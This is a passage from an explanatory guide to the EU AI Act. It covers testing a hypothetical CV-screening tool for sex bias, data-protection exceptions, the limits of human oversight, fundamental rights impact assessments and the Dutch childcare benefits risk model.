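Here m and w are the rates for men and women. The interval runs from about −0.8 to 6.8 points, so the tool might slightly favour women or might disadvantage them by more than twice the measured gap. With ten times as many CVs, the interval for the same gap is about 1.8 to 4.2 points, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

Suppose the company had decided beforehand that the tool passes if the test finds no statistically significant difference between men and women. The tool would pass the small test, because the interval includes zero, but fail the large one. This criterion too makes it easier for a company to pass by testing less.

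It would be better to let the tool pass only if the upper end of the interval is below a limit, say 2 points. The company then has to produce evidence that the gap is small, and a lack of evidence counts against it. But with the same mix of men and women, even a tool that showed no gap would need about 4,200 test CVs to pass, which a small provider may not have.

A threshold such as "2 points" is incomplete, even if the company sets it in advance, unless the company also fixes the number of CVs and decides whether it applies to the estimate or to the upper end of the interval. The company should also decide in advance whether it may repeat a failed test, because a company that keeps testing until it passes will probably pass eventually.

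Smaller groups are harder to test. If only 60 of the 400 women are over 50, the margin of error for the gap between them and the men is nearly 8 points in either direction, so the tool could treat older women much worse than everyone else without the test revealing it. Equality law may not help them either, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Parris* (2016) that two characteristics can't create discrimination in combination if neither does so alone. A provider that tested for sex and age only separately could therefore overlook a harm that Article 9 arguably covers, since the article refers to risks to fundamental rights in general.

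### Using sensitive data to detect bias

To compare groups, the company needs to know who belongs to each. Employers often avoid collecting this information so that recruiters can't misuse it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking job seekers for their gender in 2021 and hid names and photos from its recruiters. To measure fairness, Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names. This produced very few errors but left about 5 percent of people unclassified.

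EU data protection law generally forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex is not one of them, so the company needs only an ordinary legal basis to compare the tool's results for men and women. To check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, it needs an exception to the ban. Inferring ethnic origin from surnames is unlikely to avoid this requirement, because the inferred label would probably count as special-category data too.

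Article 4a of the AI Act supplies the exception. The European Union added it through the Digital Omnibus, replacing a narrower rule in Article 10 that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Those providers may use special categories of data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
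- The provider limits re-use technically and protects the data with up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data.

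Article 4a already applies, so the company can start testing before its high-risk duties begin in December 2027. It now also covers deployers, such as the supermarket chain, and the makers of other AI systems. But for them it is only a permission and expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

The ban on sharing could be awkward in practice, because the chain could ask applicants about their ethnic origin, while the company has the engineers who could retrain the tool. Read strictly, Article 4a doesn't let the chain send the company a file of applicants with their ethnic origin. The chain could run the comparison itself and pass on only the totals, which would show the company that a gap exists but make its cause harder to find. Article 4a also doesn't give anyone the data. Applicants may reasonably decline to tell a prospective employer about their religion or health, and those who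 decline may differ from those who answer.

### Reducing the gap

The company now applies its measures in the order that Article 9 sets, starting with the design. The easiest change is to delete names and any mention of sex from the CVs, but this is unlikely to be enough. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research which found that descriptions of people's occupations encode their gender, and that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when the protected characteristic isn't an input. A career break or membership of a women's football club can reveal an applicant's sex.

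The company therefore has to find out where the gap comes from. One likely source is the data, if the tool learned from past decisions by recruiters who preferred men. Kaya and Bogers suggest this may explain a gap in Jobindex's recommendation software, which learned partly from data collected when recruiters could still see names and photos. The company could retrain its CV-screening tool, replacing the old decisions with new ratings from recruiters who see only relevant experience, and stop it from deducting points for career breaks.

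Suppose that after retraining, the tool shortlists 11.2 percent of the women and still 12 percent of the men. It then shortlists 896 women, 64 fewer than it would at the men's rate, and the company has cut the harm by almost three quarters.

The company then repeats the large test with 6,000 men and 4,000 women. If the gap is again 0.8 points, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.1, and the tool misses the limit of 2 points by less than a tenth of a point, which makes it very tempting to round down. If the company's plan had provided for a second test, it could use 20,000 CVs, and the upper end for the same gap would fall to about 1.7. Otherwise, the company should improve the tool further or record that the tool failed.

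### Human oversight as a control

The next measure is to control the remaining risk, most obviously by having a recruiter check the tool's results. If she checks only the shortlist, she can't help the 64 women, who are among the 17,664 people the tool left out. Even if she read 1,000 of those people's CVs at random, she would find only three or four of the 64, and nothing would show that bias had kept them off the shortlist. Reading the CVs just below the cut-off would probably be more effective, since a small deduction matters most there.

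In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of candidates and chose whom to hire or lend to. The candidates were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate task, received a loan and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned more if a candidate they chose had added well or repaid generously.

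The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. The first 460 decided alone, while 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups how their system worked, including that relying on the generic AI might lead to discrimination.

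The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI tended to favour men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian candidates, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often overrode the AI, but this did not remove the bias. Even when the AI graded one candidate two steps higher than the other, they chose that candidate only about 55 percent of the time, although they would generally have earned more by following its recommendations. Some overrode the fair AI to pick the kind of candidate they preferred. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals were reluctant to challenge their employers' guidelines and wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI.

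This bears on the last measure in Article 9's order, information for the deployer. The professionals had received an explicit warning, and the generic AI still changed their choices. The warning may have helped somewhat, though, because the experiment had no group that used the generic AI without one. The choices were also artificial, since participants had to pick one of two strangers based on six characteristics, while a real recruiter can reject both, call a former employer or look for someone else. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, which is a fair reading of the results.

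An American experiment found much stronger effects. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose three of five candidates for an interview, with simulated AI recommendations that favoured particular racial groups. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured group up to 90 percent of the time. The task probably explains part of the difference from the European result. The American researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality and allowed only four minutes per decision, so participants had little else to base their choices on. Recruiters with thousands of similar CVs may well be in the same position.

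The field data from Jobindex are more encouraging. Kaya, who works for the company, and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs over 27 months. They divided the selection rate for women in the CV database by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. If recruiters had contacted only the candidates at the top of the software's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and searched for themselves, and 0.85 when they looked at the list first and then searched for more candidates.

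Part of this difference may come from the jobs, because recruiters decided when to use the list. The ratio also doesn't account for the kind of work each person was looking for. But the result makes sense, because Jobindex's recruiters could look beyond the software's suggestions, and they viewed about 106 CVs per job on average. The supermarket's recruiters would have to do something similar to find the 64 women, and the chain would lose some of the time it had hoped to save.

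An authority might not notice if the people overseeing the tool failed to catch its mistakes. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for human agency and oversight, such as whether a person can override the system and whether it keeps an audit trail. All seven examine controls, and none tests whether people catch mistakes. The company could test this itself with deliberately misranked CVs.

### Who may accept the remaining risk

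Suppose the recruiters add few of the rejected women to the shortlist and the company can afford no further improvement. Article 9 leaves the company to judge whether about 64 lost places a year are acceptable, although the women bear the loss. Nobody can identify these women, because the gap shows only roughly how many more should have made the shortlist.

The company might compare the tool with what it replaces. If the chain's recruiters would have shortlisted only 10 percent of the women without the tool, it gives women 96 more places a year. This is a good reason to prefer the tool to the recruiters, but not to stop improving it, and the remaining gap may still be unlawful.

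Regulators in the United States use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of another's, though Kaya and Bogers caution that the rule may not be applicable in the EU. New York City requires employers to publish such ratios for automated hiring tools. The company's tool failed the 80 percent test before retraining, with a ratio of 75 percent (9 divided by 12), and now passes with 93 percent.

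The ratio also depends on whether the company counts acceptances or rejections. Before retraining, the tool rejected 91 percent of the women and 88 percent of the men. The women's rejection rate was only 1.03 times the men's, which looks harmless, but the difference amounts to the same 240 lost places.

EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The law sets no fixed ratio for measuring that disadvantage. In the leading case, which concerned two British women who lost their jobs after little more than a year, the Court of Justice (1999) considered a rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. According to the ruling on Lexploria, a legal database, national courts must check whether "a considerably smaller percentage of women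 than men" can meet such a condition. A smaller gap can also be enough if it stays relatively constant over a long period.

That second possibility matters for software because an unchanged tool could produce much the same gap every year, whereas a recruiter's bias may vary with her mood and workload. In a later case, *Jørgensen* (also on Lexploria), the Court held that statistics count only if they cover enough people and don't reflect mere chance. With a gap of 0.8 points, the chain would need about 25,500 applicants, or 15 months of recruitment, before the 95 percent interval excluded zero. A woman who sued in the first year might therefore lose for lack of evidence, even though another might win with the same complaint a year later.

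Courts have sometimes found discrimination even when the gap between groups was small. Personnel Today reports a British case about a police force that required its officers to work rotating shifts. Ten of 435 women and one of 2,581 men could not comply. That left about 97.7 percent of the women able to comply, compared with almost 100 percent of the men, so the force would easily have passed the 80 percent test. The tribunal nevertheless found indirect sex discrimination, according to the appeal judgment on BAILII, a database of British and Irish case law. The case is old and British, so it wouldn't bind a court in the EU today, but it shows that a high ratio may not prevent a finding of discrimination.

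The comparison group can change the result too. A court might look at everyone who applied to the chain, or only at those who met the minimum requirements for the job. The company averaged over all applicants and found a gap of 0.8 points, but the gap could be much larger in a single region.

Failing a ratio test doesn't settle whether a tool is lawful either, because an employer can justify the disadvantage it causes by showing that the tool is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The chain could argue that it needs some way to handle 20,000 applications. This defence would have been weak for the original tool, since the company was able to build a fairer one. It is stronger for the retrained tool, but only as long as nobody finds a better alternative.

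The choice of fairness measure also has legal consequences. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warn that some common measures can themselves create a presumption of discrimination. If the company checked only whether the tool reproduces past hiring decisions equally accurately for men and women, it would treat those decisions as correct, including any bias in them. The paper recommends measures that don't take existing inequality for granted.

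So the company may accept the risk under Article 9, and the chain may still lose in court. The company's risk file could be important evidence because it records that the company knew about the gap, but a rejected applicant has no general right to read it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which the Digital Omnibus requires to respond without undue delay. However, they need a reason to suspect this tool, and individual rejections are unlikely to give them one.

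### Building the tool on a general-purpose model

So far the company has trained its own software, but it could instead send the CVs to a large language model, a general-purpose model trained on huge amounts of text, and build its product around the answers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* examines this case. The researchers worked with the development and compliance teams of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical tool in which an outside supplier's model extracts information from CVs, scores the applicants and helps produce a shortlist.

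The company remains responsible for the finished tool under the AI Act, but it loses its most effective measure because it can't easily retrain someone else's closed model. It can still change its instructions to the model, remove parts of the CVs before sending them, or switch to another supplier. To find the cause of a gap between men's and women's results, it can delete one item at a time from the CVs, such as a career break, and observe how the score changes. This might show that career breaks keep women off the shortlist, but not why the model gives lower scores to CVs that include them.

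The company also knows less about its own product. The supplier must give it some documentation, but the more detailed technical file, which covers the training process and main design choices, is only for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. An authority could know more about the model than the company that has to certify the hiring tool. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models largely keeps the same limits on what suppliers share.

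The AI Act requires the supplier and the company to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. However, a small firm has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms that could help, but the researchers report that it has not yet published any.

Updates are another problem. If the supplier changes the model in June, the March test on 20,000 CVs no longer applies to the model in use, and the gap of 0.8 points might have disappeared or returned to 3. The company would need advance notice of changes, or a fixed version of the model, and would have to repeat the test whenever the version changed. It should also keep any data on ethnic origin away from the supplier, because Article 4a forbids sharing it. The company can send only the CVs and match the scores with the sensitive data on its own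 computers.

The researchers' checklist for Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation rules has 94 items and 488 questions. Some of the questions would help the invented company, such as which events trigger a new round of risk management and how likely each foreseeable misuse is. But the company would still have to decide for itself what risk is acceptable, including in the case of the 64 women. The researchers have not yet tested the checklist with users, and a firm of ten people might struggle to answer 488 questions.

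An open model, which the company can download and run itself, would remove some of these difficulties. The company could keep the version fixed, retrain the model and inspect how parts of a CV affect the score. The researchers point out that even open models are hard to interpret, and that companies often choose closed ones because they perform better. A company that chose a closed model could tell the supermarket chain less about how the tool reaches its scores. The chain could then tell less to a rejected applicant who exercised her right under Article 86 to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

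## The fundamental rights impact assessment required of deployers

A company that sells exam or hiring software can't know everything about where its customers will use it, so Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess how their use of a high-risk system could affect people's rights. This fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027, along with the other duties for Annex III systems.

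Suppose a city buys the essay-scoring software for final exams at its twelve public secondary schools. The company has already completed its risk management under Article 9, but the city still has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before the schools use the software.

### Who needs a FRIA

The current text of Article 27, available in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, covers two groups of deployers:

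- Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, need a FRIA for any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure, such as software that helps control a water supply.
- Banks, insurers and other deployers need one if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

Most private companies are exempt. The supermarket chain doesn't need a FRIA for its CV-screening tool, but the city would need one to hire school caretakers with the same tool. The legislators had some reason to treat them differently, since the Charter binds public authorities more directly than companies, and people can't switch to a different welfare office. But a woman the tool wrongly rejects loses the same chance of a job either way, and most jobs are in the private sector.

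The duty also doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product. A public hospital that uses AI to find tumours in scans needs no FRIA, even if the software misses more tumours in women than in men. If a provider decides that the Article 6(3) filter exempts its system from high-risk status, deployers don't need a FRIA either, so a mistaken decision can remove both the provider's own risk assessment and the deployer's.

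### The six elements

Article 27(1) lists six elements, and the city could fill in each one with either a phrase that would fit any school in Europe or a description of its own exams.

| Element | Empty answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system | "The software supports marking." | The software scores every final essay. A teacher rereads all fails and narrow passes. The final mark decides who graduates. |
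| (b) The period and frequency of use | "Ongoing." | Every June for three years, for about 4,000 essays a year. |
| (c) The people and groups it is likely to affect | "Students." | 4,000 students, including about 500 recent immigrants, 300 students with dyslexia and many who write in a regional dialect. |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | "There may be some bias." | The software may treat dialect as bad grammar. A student who wrongly fails could lose a university place. The provider tested only 100 dialect essays. |
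| (e) How the deployer will carry out human oversight | "A teacher is always involved." | Teachers have ten minutes per essay, mark it before they see the score and can overrule the software. |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | "Students can contact the school." | A second teacher re-marks a disputed essay within five days, before university deadlines. The head of exams can suspend the software. |

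Organisations sometimes give nearly empty answers in rights assessments. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) evaluated ten completed assessments for the Dutch interior ministry. When asked how open they could be about the way their algorithm worked, several organisations answered only "very open". When asked about the quality of their data, some named who had checked it but did not give the result.

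None of the six elements covers whether the city needs the software at all, although necessity is part of the Charter's proportionality test. The city could complete the FRIA honestly without considering whether its teachers could mark the essays themselves. Element (f) concerns what happens after a risk materialises, and human oversight is the only preventive measure the elements expressly cover. Article 27 also contains no rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it doesn't forbid a deployer from using the system after a bad result.

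The city still has to obey other laws, and a FRIA that predicted serious discrimination could be used against it in court. That gives deployers a reason to change their plans if they are cautious, or to write vaguely if they are less careful.

### First use, updates and notification

The duty applies to the first use of a system. For the city, this probably means completing the assessment before the first exam, but by then it may have signed a contract and trained its teachers. Some of the organisations that Blijden and colleagues interviewed found that they could no longer meaningfully discuss why they wanted an algorithm, because it already existed. The city could avoid this by drafting the FRIA before choosing a supplier, although Article 27 doesn't require that.

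The deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed. If the schools began to use the scores to select students for advanced classes, the city would have to update its assessment. The city would be more likely to miss a gradual change, such as teachers rereading fewer essays each year, because Article 27 sets no date for a review.

In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This is sensible when the city's twelve schools use the software in the same way, because separate assessments would repeat each other. But if one school teaches mostly recent immigrants, its case may not be similar enough. The provider's assessment is an even weaker substitute, because the provider may have assumed that schools would use the software only for practice essays.

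After completing the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits a completed template, but doesn't have to wait for approval. Deployers may be exempt from notification if an authority has allowed the system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. A summary of the findings also goes into the EU's public database, according to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The public can't see the summaries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where people often have little power to find out about a system any other way.

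The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, has to provide the template. As of early December 2026, the template exists only as a draft, which the EU AI Act Newsletter reported in November. Under the Act, it is to be a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, that lets deployers comply "in a simplified manner". A common form would make it easier for authorities to compare deployers, but it could also make it easier to produce the answers in the middle column of the table.

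### Borrowing from the data protection assessment

Many deployers already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA. EU data protection law requires one when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The city's DPIA would cover, for example, who can read the essays and how long the company keeps them.

Under the original Article 27(4), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the obligations. The Digital Omnibus replaced this wording with a more practical rule, under which a deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA in the FRIA or copy them into it. The AI Office's template must allow for this.

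The Dutch evaluation contains evidence for this change. Blijden and colleagues also received six privacy assessments, which ranged from reasonable to excellent. These often included facts about data that the rights assessments lacked, and the evaluators gave credit for them. Making the same staff write out the same facts twice seems to have led to gaps rather than more careful thought.

But the evaluators also found that a thorough privacy assessment could accompany a hasty rights assessment. A DPIA can show that the city stores essays securely without showing whether the software fails good students. The amendment doesn't let a deployer leave out such harms, because the deployer may reuse only the parts of a DPIA that meet an obligation under Article 27. A FRIA full of references to a good DPIA may still look complete, and the authority may not notice which rights are missing.

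### What falls between provider and deployer

The provider assesses a product that it may sell to hundreds of schools, while the city assesses one use of it. The provider usually starts from hazards, such as a wrong score, and estimates how often they occur. The city can more easily start from particular students and work out how a wrong score would affect their right to education or their chance of challenging a decision. The provider and the city therefore each have information that the other needs.

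Both can also complete their paperwork and miss the same harm. Suppose the company's instructions tell teachers to reread doubtful essays, and the company lowers its risk estimate accordingly. The city copies the instruction into the human oversight section of its FRIA. Neither checks whether teachers have time to reread essays in June. The city may also assume that the company has tested the system on essays in dialect, while the company assumes that schools in dialect regions will run their own tests.

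FRA found something similar in asylum procedures, where one system searches interviews for information that officials should pass on to the security authorities. Its provider ruled out any effect on the right to asylum because the system doesn't influence the decision to grant it. A deployer remarked that people "rarely incriminate themselves". The deployer received no feedback from the security authorities, which it called "our black box". So neither the provider nor the deployer could say what happened to the people whose interviews the system had flagged.

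A better example is a tool that assesses young children's reading. One deployer realised that the tool might underrate children who spoke another language at home, because they didn't know certain words or references. It asked the provider to change the texts and to let teachers register second-language learners. The provider might never have found the problem in its own tests, and the deployer could not have fixed it alone.

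FRA recommends that deployers use the FRIA to check whether the provider has supplied all the information Article 13 requires. This check would help the city discover that the company tested only 100 dialect essays. But it also depends on the customer caring about fundamental rights, and one provider told FRA that its customers had not shown enough interest in them to justify internal guidelines on the subject.

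### Three ways to do the assessment

Since Article 27 lists elements and not a method, deployers will look for one elsewhere. The best documented is the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, known as FRAIA in English and IAMA in Dutch. Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry in 2021. A team with legal, technical and practical knowledge discusses 57 questions in four parts:

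1. Why does the organisation want the algorithm, and on what legal basis? (8 questions)
2. What data does it use, and how does it work? (23 questions)
3. How will the organisation use it, and with what effects? (19 questions)
4. How does it affect human rights? (7 questions)

In the last part, the team identifies the rights at stake and the specific laws that protect them, and judges how seriously the algorithm affects each right. It then considers whether the algorithm would achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive alternative exists, and whether the result strikes a reasonable balance between everyone's rights and interests. These questions are close to the Charter's proportionality test. The city would have to explain why it couldn't pay teachers to mark the essays instead. Neither ALTAI's general rights questions nor Article 27 clearly requires that explanation.

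The Catalan data protection authority published a different model in 2025, developed with the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero. It has more in common with product safety. The assessor describes the system and the rights it could affect, rates the risk to each right, chooses measures to reduce it, and rates the risk again. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with how many people are exposed to it. Severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it, so a wrong score that a teacher corrects the next day counts for less than a lost university place. Each right keeps its own rating, so the city couldn't use excellent data security to offset a high risk of discrimination, as it could with a single combined score.

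The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to the FRIA in December 2025. Both organisations work in human rights, where assessments usually follow the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights. Under those principles, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. Companies can't make up for a violation by doing good elsewhere, and they are expected to consult the people they may affect.

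The approaches differ most in how they treat benefits. Under the Dutch method, the hours that teachers save can count in the final balance. The Catalan severity rating excludes them, and under the UN principles they would not excuse harm to a student. The Dutch method suits a public body best, because a city has to justify interfering with rights and can't do so without discussing its aims and the alternatives. But an organisation can most easily talk itself into a project when it strikes the final balance. Rating the harm to each right separately beforehand, as in the Catalan model, would make that harder.

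FRA's own suggestion combines the two in four steps. The assessor first describes the system, then identifies the people it could affect, then assesses and reduces the impact on their rights. The assessment always covers privacy, equality and access to a remedy, plus any other rights that matter in the setting. Finally, the assessor decides whether the interference is necessary and whether the benefits justify the risks, compared with alternatives that may not involve AI. The process is short enough for a small town to use, but it doesn't separately mention the essence of a right.

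Affected people have the weakest position in the assessment. FRA calls it crucial to consult them or their representatives, but Article 27 doesn't require it. The Dutch method lists a citizens' panel among the possible participants, though some organisations that tried the method wondered what a panel would add. For the essay software, students who write in dialect could probably explain its value easily.

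### How organisations assess rights now

FRA's study is the broadest published look at current practice. Its researchers interviewed 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 organisations that were both, and 12 experts, holding 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered AI systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The researchers also gathered the views of 18 members of the public in interviews or small groups.

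The main finding is that none of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also looked for bias, which FRA considers an improvement on its 2020 findings. One education provider was a partial exception. It described a structured method aligned with data protection law and the AI Act, but the method doesn't appear to have covered fundamental rights in general.

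The rights that interviewees overlooked were often the most obvious ones. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in public benefits mentioned the right to social security. They may have protected these rights without naming them, as a teacher does when worrying about unfair marks. But deployers will find it hard to complete element (d) for a right that nobody involved in the assessment has thought of.

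Complaint handling was another weak point. One deployer of a reading assessment sent parents a letter describing its analyses as "completely objective", and there was no formal way to complain about the results. Most respondents relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, but the Commission's own experiment with recruiters and bank staff makes that less reassuring.

The interviews also show that organisations might apply the Article 6(3) filter unevenly. People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One respondent thought a system was not high-risk because it didn't process personal data, and another because existing safeguards had ruled out every risk, but neither reason is a test in the Act. The provider of a tool that assesses children's reading called the assessment a "narrow procedural task" because the tool was a small part of a larger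 system. FRA wants the Commission to interpret the filter narrowly and to delete some of its conditions if providers abuse them.

Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common these findings are. FRA struggled to find participants, and because it promised them anonymity, outsiders can't check the descriptions of particular systems. The high-risk duties did not yet apply and the guidance didn't exist, so the findings aren't fair evidence that Article 27 has failed. They do show how much organisations had to learn. FRA is also not a neutral observer of the FRIA, because it has long called for compulsory rights assessments and is helping the AI Office with the template.

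Many respondents were nevertheless optimistic about the Act. A deployer in employment compared it to data protection law, which it believed had driven out "cowboy" companies, and expected the Act to separate good AI suppliers from bad ones. An education provider welcomed the pressure on everyone in the field to "pull their socks up". One expert believed that if officials had considered fundamental rights before the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, they would probably have abandoned the system. Several people wanted a template or checklist, and one suggested an AI service that would interview staff and assess their answers, though letting software judge a rights assessment would largely defeat its purpose.

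### What happened when Dutch public bodies tried it

Dutch public bodies have more experience than most with fundamental rights impact assessments. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis et al., 2024) reports on 15 trials that began in 2023, at organisations including the tax administration, the military police and several cities. In the standard format, groups of three to twenty people held five hours of discussion, usually over two or three days.

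According to the report, participants who had been sceptical were always pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing from colleagues in other fields, and outside developers helped explain how the algorithms worked. But many found the process slow, and some developers pointed out that they would have to charge for their time. The method also had no guidelines for judging when an answer was good enough, so organisations didn't know. Straatman and colleagues worried that people would treat the questions as boxes to tick.

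They also argue that an organisation has reason to change or stop a project if the assessment shows a disproportionate effect on human rights. A favourable assessment doesn't mean that the project should go ahead, since there may be other objections. In some trials, the team found no effect on fundamental rights but discovered ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible.

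The good reviews should be read with some caution. Utrecht University, which developed the method, ran about half the trials and helped write the report, and the government's own IT consultants ran the rest. All the participating organisations volunteered, and the ministry had to look beyond the municipalities it first invited to find enough of them.

Blijden and colleagues provide a tougher test by rating 570 answers in ten completed assessments from five organisations. Four assessments were good, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. In the human rights part, 35 percent of answers were incomplete, compared with 18 percent in the part on how the organisation would use the algorithm.

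The failures concerned the points that matter most for proportionality. Three of the ten assessments didn't make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. Necessity was the part of the rights test most often left incomplete, mainly because organisations had not looked into alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Many assessments described effects on citizens from the organisation's point of view. The best assessments named each right and the law behind it, gave evidence that the algorithm would work, and considered options that didn't use technology.

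Expertise seems to explain much of the difference. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. Several paid for a facilitator, but this didn't reliably improve the answers, because the facilitators mostly managed the process. Mixed teams worked fairly well for the earlier parts but less well for the rights test, where participants tended to argue from their own positions. A city that wants a good FRIA might do better to pay for two days of a lawyer's time than for a longer meeting.

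This evaluation has limits too. The ministry invited dozens of organisations and only five took part, probably including some that were proud of their work, so the average assessment could be worse. The researchers judged whether the answers were complete and consistent but could not check whether they were true. They also found that all five organisations had started discussing ethics, which they had hardly done before, and that a good discussion could still produce a poor document. Such discussions benefit the organisation but are less useful to a market surveillance authority, which receives only the document.

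Some of these problems may already be fixed. The Netherlands published a new version of the method in February 2026, too late for the evaluation to cover it. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) still presents the method as a tool for both discussion and decisions, and it also covers algorithms that don't use AI. Public bodies can use it to meet the FRIA duty, according to *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (Dialogic, 2026), a notice from the firm that helped develop it. No evaluation of the new version has appeared yet.

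A better questionnaire helps only if organisations use it. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. The count covered any kind of risk assessment, and many of the systems did routine internal work that would never need a FRIA. But the Dutch parliament had asked the government in 2022 to make human rights assessments compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people or make decisions about them. Two years later, risk assessment was still not routine, despite political pressure, a free method and government-funded help.

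## Dutch welfare risk-scoring: the benefits scandal and Amsterdam's trial

The Dutch parliament's demand for human rights assessments followed a scandal over childcare benefits. For years the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud, using, among other tools, a risk-scoring model that counted foreign nationality against applicants. In 2019, as the scandal was breaking, the city of Amsterdam began designing a risk-scoring model for welfare applications. The city took much more care than the tax authority had, but it ended the project after finding that it could not rule out discrimination.

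### The tax authority's risk model

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for formal childcare, and about 583,000 Dutch households were receiving it in 2020. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, pays claims before checking them, so parents don't have to wait for their money, but dishonest applicants can collect it too. From 2011 the office focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal group brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

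The office started using a risk model in 2013. According to a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared new applications with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Every month, staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. They could not see which indicators had produced a score, so they did not know why an application had been flagged. During the check, the office could withhold the payment, and it usually asked the parent for documents.

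One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreign nationality raised the score, though never enough to make it high without other indicators. The surviving documents show that the office used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said its use began in 2013. The office dropped it because it no longer helped to predict errors. Unfairness doesn't seem to have been a reason, so the office might well have kept the indicator if it had still helped.

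The office had some reason to look at nationality, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands legally. But the indicator made a Belgian living legally in Utrecht look riskier than her Dutch neighbour, although both qualified. The data protection authority pointed out that the office could instead have used an indicator of whether applicants met the residence conditions. It concluded that using nationality was unnecessary, and discriminatory because it had no objective justification. This reasoning is close to the Charter's proportionality test, which the indicator failed regardless of how well it predicted errors.

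In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality. The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need, and had searched by nationality when it looked for organised fraud. In 2014, for example, it responded to a fraud signal by requesting data on every benefit applicant with Ghanaian nationality, including 6,074 who had applied for childcare benefit. The minister accepted the findings, and the tax authority admitted that it had gone too far in fighting fraud and had paid too little attention to proportionality.

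It had been less open at first, telling the data protection authority in July 2017 that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The head of the benefits office corrected this only in April 2019. The investigation had begun with a tip-off, without which the indicator might never have become public.

### The harm that came from the recovery rules

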